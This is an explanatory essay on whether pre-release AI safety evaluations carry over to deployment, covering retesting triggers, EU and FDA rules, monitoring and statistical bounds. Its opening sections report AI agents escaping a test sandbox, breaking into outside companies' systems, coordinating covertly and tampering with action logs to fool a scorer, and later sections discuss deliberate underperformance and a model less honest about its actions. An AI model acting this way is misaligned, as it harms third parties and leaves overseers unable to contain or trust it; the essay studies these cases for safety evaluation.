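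In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolation of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents obtained a limited amount of private data and that most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI never meant to release.

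*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

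Some agents refused to join the attack, but many recognised that it was outside their task and joined anyway. They gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had answers that would have earned full marks, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

The test's difficulty contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. The agents discussed some tasks with one another, and 93% of these came from the unsolved 198. Evaluators need tasks near the limit of a model's ability to find that limit, but the agents hardly ever gave up on such tasks.

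OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a test it built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The incident is therefore a poor estimate of what customers would see. It also shows a conflict in test design, because removing safeguards to learn about the model removes barriers that would have contained it.

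OpenAI set the scope of the independent investigation and could redact private information, though Wijk and colleagues say they mention every redaction important to their conclusions. They had six days and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Instances of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have noticed any.

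OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. That is about one run in 47,000, although the rate must be higher among runs that could reach the internet.

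Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April, about three months before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of internet access, and told the affected organisations four days later. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments and reports that Anthropic temporarily halted training.

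All three Claude models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. Evaluators usually worry about the opposite mistake. A model with no bad aims can do real damage if it mistakes a real company for part of a simulation, and more realistic tests could make this mistake more common. Developers therefore need models that stay within their permissions even when they think they are in a simulation.

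These incidents gave researchers a record of how models behave with real power, which a safe test can't provide. Some of the harm fell on other organisations, none of which had agreed to take part.

### Are current models strategic enough?

Some people accept the argument in principle but think current models are too impulsive for it to apply. To carry out the plan, a model would need a stable aim, an accurate idea of which tests it will face before release, and enough restraint to pass up opportunities in thousands of separate conversations.

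The July incidents support this view. A model waiting until deployment to misbehave would have had good reason to behave well in a cybersecurity test. Instead, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during one, for no benefit, and wrote down their reasoning where investigators could read it. Some tampered with the records of their own actions, but in every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated purpose was to fool an automatic scorer, not people. Anthropic's models had real access and didn't realise it. Tests that catch this much misbehaviour are still useful.

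But the agents made up for some of their individual weaknesses by working together. They passed notes to newer agents, divided the work and sometimes ruined their own chances on a task to get information for the group. An agent's short memory is less reassuring if it can leave instructions for the next one.

Models can also describe the cautious strategy. According to *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness*, by May 2026 Claude, GPT and Gemini models that were asked how they would act if they were misaligned would say they should behave carefully even without signs of a test. Describing a strategy is very different from following it, but these answers suggest that lack of understanding won't be the obstacle for long.

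A model without a strategy isn't necessarily safe in deployment either. The LessWrong researchers point out that a language model might behave more like an actor who takes on different characters than an agent with fixed aims. Such a model could take on a harmful character after release even if it concealed nothing during the tests.

For current models, the safe-to-dangerous shift is probably a smaller problem than ordinary failures of containment and supervision. That judgement rests on how particular models behaved in mid-2026, so a developer who relies on it will need new evidence for each more capable model.

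## Which changes after testing call for new tests?

A more capable model is the most obvious reason to test again, but an evaluation can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Its result supports a deployment only while the linking assumption holds, and ordinary product decisions can break that assumption. A developer might rewrite the standing instructions, add a tool, or loosen a classifier that blocked too many harmless requests. The developer knows when each of these changes will happen, so it can test them beforehand. It has less control over customers who connect the model to their own software, and it may learn only from usage records that a different group of people has started using the product.

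Growth in usage matters even if the individual uses stay the same. Suppose a model causes a serious failure in one use out of a million. At 10,000 uses a month, the developer can expect about one failure every eight years. At 10 million uses a month, it can expect ten failures a month. The estimated harm rate is still correct, but the developer may no longer be willing to accept it.

Small changes can also add up. If a developer releases ten updates and each raises the harm rate by 15%, the rate roughly quadruples (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05). A small test that compares each version with the previous one will probably miss the increase, which is much more likely to show up in a comparison with the last fully tested version.

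The developer usually decides whether a change is large enough to call for new tests, though regulators have begun to limit its discretion.

### The European Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the European Union's most detailed rules on retesting advanced models. It applies to models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models with a significant impact on the EU market.

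The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says it imposes no obligations. The obligations come from the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers that sign the Code get simpler supervision, focused on whether they keep their commitments, but keeping them doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

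The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

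Under the Code, an evaluation has to match the context in which the developer expects the model to be used, for example by giving the model equivalent tools. The developer has to consider the products it plans to build and how it knows customers already use similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use for the new model. If customers run its current model as an agent with network access, the developer can't evaluate the next one only as a chatbot. The evaluators also have to be at least as good as the relevant attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities.

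The developer must explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, which is close to stating the linking assumption. It must also show that its results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. One accepted way is to document how the test environment differs from the real world, which informs a regulator of the differences but doesn't remove them.

**Reusing evidence.** A developer doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It can also skip some steps, including outside evaluations, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, this requires that:

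- the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm
- the new model scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences
- no known difference between the models, including in their tools and safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk materially

The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the model in detail and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If the model loses its reference status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped steps.

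The benchmark condition works better for abilities than for behaviour. Two models with similar scores can react very differently to the same change, as two similar Qwen-3 models did when Lei and colleagues turned on reasoning mode. The third condition covers differences in behaviour only if someone knows about them or has reason to suspect them.

**Events that require a new assessment.** A developer has to repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the risks. Samwald and colleagues give these examples:

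- a condition that the developer listed beforehand as one that would invalidate its reasons has occurred
- the model's abilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for example through more training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- people's use of the model, or the systems that include it, have changed materially
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
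- new developments cast serious doubt on the earlier evaluations or greatly improve the available methods

If the developer deliberately changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem.

Developers also have to update the assessment of their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed. A model could therefore reach ten times as many users, in new professions and countries, without a scheduled review. A review would then happen only if the developer noticed the change in use and decided it was material.

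The Code also requires lighter tests at trigger points, such as a certain amount of time, training compute or user access. These tests can detect a problem early, but the developer again chooses the trigger points and must justify them.

The Code doesn't define "materially" with a number. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers decide for themselves which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The Code partly answers this objection, because signatories must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, but the public may not see them.

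### Triggers in company frameworks

Companies also have their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. The companies commit to testing whether a model is approaching a threshold and to adding safeguards if it is.

Earlier versions of three frameworks used different criteria for when to run those tests. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning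 progress. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered new frontier models. It also covered significant changes in how an existing model was deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes meant the existing safety reports no longer reasonably applied.

Companies revise these documents often, so they are better examples of how to write a trigger than guides to current policy. A compute multiple gives staff a definite point at which to test, but it doesn't cover changes that need no training, such as giving an existing model the power to make payments. OpenAI's wording could cover that change, but OpenAI would decide whether it is significant.

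### Agreeing on changes beforehand

Under a 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI describes three parts of the plan: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods and pass marks for testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

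Suppose a manufacturer sells a program that looks for signs of stroke in adults' brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the program for new scanners and release each new version to hospitals if that version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The plan wouldn't cover using the program on children, so the manufacturer would have to follow the FDA's usual rules for that change.

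The main advantage is that the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before it spends money on the new version or knows the result. Under the European Code, by contrast, a developer may have to decide whether a change is material when a finished product is waiting for release.

This works best for a device with one purpose and a clear measure of success. A developer of a general-purpose model can't list all its future changes, but it could agree on tests for some recurring ones, such as support for a new language or an update to a safety classifier. It would need to replace the test material regularly, because repeatedly adjusting a model to pass the same test may raise its score without improving much else.

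A change plan also covers only deliberate changes, so the manufacturer can't rely on it to detect when a hospital starts treating different patients.

### Can monitoring replace advance testing?

A developer could monitor the system in use and test again when its results get worse, instead of trying to anticipate every change. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works for a safety gate, which passes on a model's answer only if a reliability score is high enough and might leave the rest to a person. The gate's precision is the share of passed answers that are correct, and its coverage is the share of requests whose answers it passes.

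To certify a gate, a team checks its precision on new examples with known answers. Suppose the gate passes n examples and E of the answers are wrong. To show that the error rate is below 10%, the team calculates the chance of seeing E or fewer errors if the true rate were exactly 10%:

P(at most E errors) = Σ C(n, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to E

If the team accepts a 5% risk of certifying a gate that misses the target, it certifies the gate when a gate with a 10% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of making so few errors. With no errors, 29 examples are enough, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%.

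Certification requires many more examples when a team wants separate guarantees, such as one for each of 50 tools, and when the true error rate is close to the limit. Priye and colleagues calculate that if the true rate is 5%, each tool needs 450 passed examples for an 80% chance of certification, or 22,500 in total. If the true rate is 9%, each needs 13,407, or about 670,000 in total. A company that needs new examples after every change might not be able to collect that many.

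The researchers then tested what happens when conditions change after certification. They used five classifiers that sort requests to a virtual assistant, including some the assistant can't handle.

One set of tests created a label shift by changing how common these out-of-scope requests were. Another created a concept shift by keeping the requests the same and turning some of the classifiers' confident correct answers into errors.

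| Shift | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% | Keep the old gate | 75.3% | Not reported |
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% | Reweight using the true proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% | Reweight using estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept shift of 5% | Recalibrate with new labelled examples | 91.3% | 51.7% |
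| Concept shift of 10% | Recalibrate with new labelled examples | No gate certified | 0% |

The team can correct a label shift with its old examples if it knows the new proportions. It samples those examples so that 30% are out of scope, then recalibrates the gate. But the corrected gate passed fewer than half the requests. Out-of-scope requests are harder to certify, and the correction discards data. If 6.25% of the old examples were out of scope, the team would have to drop about five-sixths of the in-scope ones to reach 30%, leaving about 210 of every 1,000 examples. With estimated proportions, the gate passed more requests but fell short of the paper's usual 90% target.

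Old examples don't help with a concept shift, in which the correct answer to a question changes. For example, an assistant might tell patients whether they can take two medicines together. If doctors discover that one combination is dangerous, patients may keep asking the same question, but the assistant's old answer is now wrong. A monitor that compares this month's questions with last month's would find no difference. The developer needs new correct answers. In the experiment, even these restored precision only at about half coverage, and no gate qualified at a shift of 10%.

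Priye and colleagues also tried a monitor that obtained correct answers for 5% of the traffic and checked for a problem 40 times. It detected only 11.3% of concept shifts of 2.5% within 2,000 probes.

These were small classifiers with artificial errors, so the percentage won't carry over to an AI agent. A monitor that labels more of the traffic would also react sooner. But small changes are hard to detect in any system, because each labelled answer provides little evidence of them. If an error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, the relative entropy between the two rates is about 0.0057, so it takes about 520 labelled answers on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the rate has changed. If the company labels 5% of its traffic, the system will have given about 10,400 answers by then, including roughly 260 extra errors.

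### Harms that cannot be undone

Such a delay is easier to accept when the harm can be reversed, as when a shop can refund 260 customers who got the wrong price, than when it can't, as with 260 overdoses at a hospital.

For rare and severe harms, a company might act on the first case it finds. If it checks a random share s of all uses after they happen, an average of 1/s harmful uses will have occurred by the time it finds the first one. If it checks 5% of uses, that average is 20, however rare harmful uses are. Even if the company checks every use, it finds the first harm only after it has happened.

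Monitoring after the fact is a poor substitute for advance testing when even one failure is unacceptable. In those cases, the company needs to require human approval for dangerous actions or withhold the permissions that make them possible. A monitor that can pause a run before it does damage, like the one OpenAI added for its long-running model, can also help. Because such a monitor acts as a safeguard, the company has to test whether it stops harmful actions in time.

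Monitoring can show that new tests are needed before harm occurs. For example, a company may notice that customers have added a tool, that tasks are getting longer or that a safeguard is blocking more dangerous attempts. The Code includes near misses among its grounds for reassessment, so developers can also learn from failed attempts.

The AI Office treats monitoring as an addition to pre-release testing. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office told signatories in July 2026 that data on real use can inform their risk assessments. But developers don't always have good data on real use. If they publish a model's weights, other people can run it where the developer can't monitor it. Problems can also go unnoticed on a developer's own systems, as Anthropic's earliest break-in did for about three months. According to Uuk, the Commission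 has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Fixed triggers or judgement?

The best argument for fixed triggers is that a company can't easily reinterpret them when a test would delay a release. An outsider with access to the records can check whether the company retested every time a model got a new permission, but there is much more room to argue about whether a model has "materially changed."

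Fixed triggers can also waste effort and miss dangers. Permission to read a public weather service would count the same as permission to send money. A developer could stay just below a compute limit, or split one large change into several that each fall below it. Evaluators who understand the model can recognise when a small change to its instructions is dangerous, even if no rule mentions it.

But these evaluators often work for the company that wants to release the product. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. A developer that releases an update every two weeks can't fully evaluate each one before starting on the next, so it has a strong incentive to conclude that most updates are immaterial. That conclusion will often be correct, which makes the exceptions easier to miss.

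Fixed triggers for new tests make sense for changes that are easy to identify and could cause irreversible harm, such as a new power to act or the removal of a safeguard. Evaluators can then judge how much testing each change needs and add tests for changes that no trigger covers.

The developer also has an interest in keeping its list of conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting the risks short. With fewer conditions listed, it clearly has to reassess the model on fewer occasions and has more room to argue about whether a change was material. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups similarly complain that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and argue that the EU should be able to verify them. The AI Office could start by comparing the lists it receives and asking developers why they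 left out conditions that a competitor named.

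## What can an evaluation claim, given the conditions it covered?

A developer can't list what would invalidate a safety claim unless the claim states the conditions it depends on. Lin and colleagues argue that these conditions, the claim's domain, are "part of the claim itself" rather than a qualification to add afterwards.

Lin and colleagues give the example of companies testing self-driving cars in California, which reported how often the automated system disengaged. Each company chose its own cars and routes, so a low figure could mean a good system or an easy route. The reports were useful for monitoring, but people also used them to rank companies, which the data couldn't support. Lin and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with the decision they need to make and then work out what evidence it requires.

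### Four claims

The coding agent's original 500 test jobs were too short and tidy to represent its work. Suppose the evaluation team replaces them with 520 jobs picked at random from the past three months of requests, and again finds no harm. The team might want to make any of four claims.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent can delete data that nobody asked it to touch | One correctly scored case that the team can reproduce |
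| Under named conditions, the agent does harm in fewer than 0.6% of jobs | Enough independent jobs, picked at random from those conditions, and scorers who notice the harm |
| Even in the worst of ten named conditions, the harm rate is below 1% | Enough jobs in each of the ten |
| The agent is safe to use at this company | Bounds on the relevant harm rates, a reason to expect them to hold outside the test, controls for whatever the test left out, and a decision about how much harm is acceptable |

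The 520 clean jobs don't support the first claim. One bad job would have been enough to establish it, even without a representative sample. AISI's test, for example, established that GPT-6 Astra can carry out a supply-chain attack in a simulation.

A developer can act on a bad result without knowing how often customers will run into the problem. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI would have needed much stronger evidence to claim that the model was safe than it needed to scrap the release.

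### The bound from a clean run

If the agent does harm in a share p of jobs and the jobs are independent, the chance that n jobs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057 = 0.57%

That is about one job in 174. An approximation is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians have used this "rule of three" in medicine since the 1980s, and Kaur applies it to AI evaluations.

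The 95% describes the method's reliability. A team that always calculates its bounds this way will set them too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's true rate is below 0.57%, because that probability would also depend on what the team believed before the test. The true rate could be zero, or it could be 0.5%, which would mean an average of ten harmful jobs a month if the agent does 2,000.

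If one of the 520 jobs had gone wrong, the bound would have been 0.91%. If the company then corrected the agent, it would need to run new jobs to get a valid bound. Zero failures on the same 520 jobs wouldn't give one, because the engineers would have corrected the agent with those jobs in mind.

### Rarer harms need far more tests

The number of tests grows in proportion to how rare the harm is. Kaur's figures, which hold up when recalculated, give two standards.

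| Harm rate | Clean trials needed to rule it out with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed to shift the odds tenfold towards half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The last column compares two hypotheses, for example that the rate is 1% and that it is 0.5%. A clean run is more likely if the rate is 0.5%, so it shifts the odds toward the lower rate. The shift a developer needs depends on the stakes. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and deploying a model with the higher rate would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the odds have to shift by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials when the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

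A run of 520 trials without harm is good evidence against a harm rate of 1% but very weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%, because a model with the lower rate would pass 59% of the time.

Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as a practical limit and concludes that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for harms too rare to test within that limit, and rely on other evidence instead. The limit depends heavily on what each trial involves. OpenAI has replayed more than 100,000 chats, since each takes one response and an automatic grader. Most companies could run far fewer than 100,000 overnight coding jobs.

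Showing that a new model is safer than the old one takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 trials of each model. With 520 trials of each, the chance is about 23% in Kaur's simulation. An improvement reported on a benchmark of that size may be due to chance.

### Repeated and similar tests

These calculations assume independent trials, but evaluators often write many versions of one prompt or run the same task several times. If the agent handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra version adds less information than an independent trial would.

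Suppose the team had picked only 52 job requests and run each one ten times. If every repeat had the same outcome as the first run, the team would have only 52 independent results, and the bound would be 5.6%. Usually the repeats are only partly alike. A common shortcut, for groups of m trials whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, is:

effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.1, the 520 runs are equivalent to 520/1.9 ≈ 274 independent runs, which gives a bound of about 1.1%. Kaur warns that this is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies from group to group. That model gives a bound of about 0.8%.

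A run with no failures provides no information about the correlation, because every result is the same. The team would have to estimate it from an earlier test that had some failures, or choose a cautious value.

Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 shows how the unit of counting can change a result. Kaur describes a test of 328 prompts in which four of the prompts (1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%) drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses. If all the harmful ones came from those four prompts, that rate is between 0.24% and 1.2%.

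### Use that the test left out

Suppose that 60 of the coding agent's 2,000 monthly jobs need an outside service, such as a payment provider, that the sealed copy can't imitate. The 520 test jobs therefore represent 97% of the agent's use, and nobody has tested the other 3%. Without any evidence about those jobs, the team has to allow for all of them going wrong:

overall bound = covered share × bound from the test + untested share × 100%

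| Clean jobs | Share of use covered | Calculation | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 97% | 0.97 × 0.57% + 3% | 3.6% |
| 5,200 | 97% | 0.97 × 0.058% + 3% | 3.1% |
| 520 | 99% | 0.99 × 0.57% + 1% | 1.6% |

Running ten times as many jobs barely lowers the bound, which would stay at or above 3% however many the team ran. If the team instead builds an imitation of the most common outside service and includes jobs that use it in a sample of 520, only 20 jobs a month remain untested and the bound falls by more than half.

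The calculation requires the 520 jobs to be independent and randomly sampled from the covered use. It also requires the scorers to notice every harmful action, the agent to behave in the sealed copy as it does in real use, and the untested share to be no higher next month than it was in the records.

The assumption that every untested job goes wrong is deliberately pessimistic. If the team could show that at most 10% of those jobs would be harmful, the first bound would fall from 3.6% to about 0.9%. The team would need evidence for the 10%, perhaps from similar services that it can imitate, and blocking the 60 jobs might be easier.

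With a fixed budget, covering more conditions leaves fewer jobs to test each one. If 5% of jobs run longer than eight hours, a random sample of 520 contains about 26 of them. If no harm is found in any of the 520, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57% overall but 11% for long jobs. All the harm could be in long jobs, so if they grew to 25% of the total, the same results would support an overall bound of only about 2.7% (25% × 10.9%).

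If the team split its 520 jobs equally among ten conditions, each would have 52 jobs and a bound of 5.6%. To claim that the rate is below 1% in the worst condition, the team needs 299 clean jobs in every condition, or 2,990 in total. It doesn't need a stricter standard for each condition, because it would make a false claim only if the worst condition had a rate of at least 1% and still produced 299 clean jobs, which has less than a 5% chance.

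In return, the team gets a claim that holds for any mix of the ten conditions, even if one of them becomes more common. The claim doesn't cover an eleventh condition. If the set contains infinitely many possibilities, as an uncertainty set usually does, the team can't test each one and has to assume something about how the harm rate varies between them.

A company can measure its coverage if it keeps good records, but outsiders who test a public chatbot usually can't. Using several benchmarks may not help them much. In Kaur's comparison, AdvBench and HarmBench differed about as much from each other as from ordinary queries, so a pass on both isn't much better evidence about everyday queries than a pass on one.

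Those distances can't be converted into the share of deployment use that an evaluation covered, because they measure how similar texts look. A model may respond differently to two similar requests, or the same way to two dissimilar ones.

### Claims that a model lacks an ability

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, examine what such a claim assumes. The two researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focus on three assumptions about existing models:

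- **The evaluators have thought of every relevant way to cause the harm.** They may be able to do this for human attackers, with help from experts, but an AI system may notice a route that people don't.
- **A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one.** If there is another way to do the dangerous task, a model might fail the test and still succeed.
- **The evaluators got the model to do its best.** A better prompt, extra tools or further training might reveal an ability that the test missed, and a model might also underperform deliberately.

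Suppose a company claims that its coding agent can't escape its sandbox, and its evidence is that the agent failed five escape exercises. Those exercises might all involve weaknesses in the operating system, while the agent could get out through a badly configured network. OpenAI had a problem of this kind in September 2026, when an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

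Evaluators can test the third assumption with a positive control, a model that they know has the ability. Suppose a team of testers gets the dangerous behaviour in 90% of its attempts with such models. It also reports success in 10% of attempts with models that lack the ability, perhaps because of scoring errors. If the team fails with a new model, the odds that the model has the ability fall by a factor of nine:

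(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

If the team reports success with 85% of the models that lack the ability, the factor is only 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. So a high success rate alone does not make a failed attempt informative. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable control models but almost never report the success rate on them.

An attempt here means a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each adapted to the last answer, has made one attempt. Counting the prompts as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. The control is also inconclusive if the new model hides its ability and the control model doesn't.

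Claims about future models need further assumptions. One is that a weaker version of a dangerous ability will appear first, early enough for developers to notice it and stop.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and have outside experts review the reasons for them. If the reasons are inadequate, they would halt development, even if no test has found a danger. They also think that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so the rule could stop a lot of work. Whether that is reasonable depends on who should bear the burden of proof. People who think a catastrophe is plausible will want the developer to bear it, but others will object to holding models back for dangers that nobody has demonstrated. Regulators on both sides of this dispute need to know the assumptions, so the case for publishing them doesn't depend on who is right.

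### Safety cases

Other industries have a standard document for this kind of reasoning, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK AI Security Institute's definition, which Anthropic has adopted, requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case that omits the application and the environment is therefore incomplete.

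*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. It defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, so a safety case for one group of users doesn't automatically apply to another.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four categories. Three of them would apply to the coding agent, each with its own assumption:

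| Type of argument | For the coding agent | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It has no credentials for the live database | Nobody grants them by mistake |
| Control | A person reviews its changes before customers get them | The reviewer notices dangerous ones |
| Trustworthiness | It did no harm in 520 jobs, although it could have | It behaves the same way in real use |

The fourth, deference to credible AI advisers, is for much more powerful systems.

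The company can combine these arguments, and a failure in one may not matter if another holds. But the assumptions can fail together. For example, an engineer in a hurry might both grant live credentials and skip the review.

Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for advanced models and says a complete one could run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, it would establish an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe. If the acceptable probability is very low, ordinary testing can't establish that bound by itself, so most of the argument would have to rest on controls, limits on access and knowledge of how the model works.

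OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

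Some of its guidelines turn assumptions into things a developer can measure. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often a model recognises a test and set thresholds that block further progress. With such a threshold, staff know when to stop relying on good behaviour in tests. Other guidelines call for using versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox, and for keeping unalterable records of the agents' actions.

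The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use by OpenAI's staff or customers, so a developer that met all of them would still need a separate argument before release.

They also include a section on residual risk and ask for dissenting views in the form of pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Pre-mortems are a good way to find assumptions that the argument's writers no longer notice. thezvi welcomes the list, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that the approach relies on enumerating risks, so a case would miss any risk that nobody lists.

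By November, OpenAI reported using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. At each stage, the company judges whether the protections are enough for the model's abilities and what it can access.

It makes sense to review each stage separately because the arguments change from one stage to the next. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes without live internet access. The sandboxing argument no longer applies once employees use the model for practical work with wider access, so the company has to rely more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

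The stated scope also shows what a developer has left out. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to externally released models. They cover internal use only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight. Internal use can also cause harm, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

### Published results against this standard

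Most published results give too little information for a reader to calculate a bound. Kaur reviewed nine public reports on models from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Only one result, the Claude 2 test, included exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials, and no report gave the correlation between trials. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it covers no reports from 2026.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention by its long-running model in the several weeks since it restored access, but it didn't say how many runs that covered. There could have been 100 runs, which would put an upper bound of 3% on the rate of serious circumvention, or 10,000, which would lower the bound to 0.03%. Neither bound would account for incidents that the monitors missed.

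The results on simulated coding tasks in GPT-6 Astra's system card are much easier to use. There were 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, a rate of 0.063%, and the 95% upper bound is about 0.083% if the tasks are independent. They probably aren't entirely independent, since they all came from one company's employees, who may give the agent many similar jobs. The bound also applies only to work like theirs and to misbehaviour that the monitor can recognise, so it doesn't cover a security firm whose jobs resemble AISI's scenarios.

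Kaur proposes a reporting template that would make these comparisons easier. It includes the unit of counting, the exact numbers, the correlation, the success rate on a control model and the strongest claim the test supports. A laboratory already has most of this information when it finishes a test. The control results are harder to get, because the laboratory also needs to estimate how often its testers report success on a safe model.

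### A model claim for the coding agent

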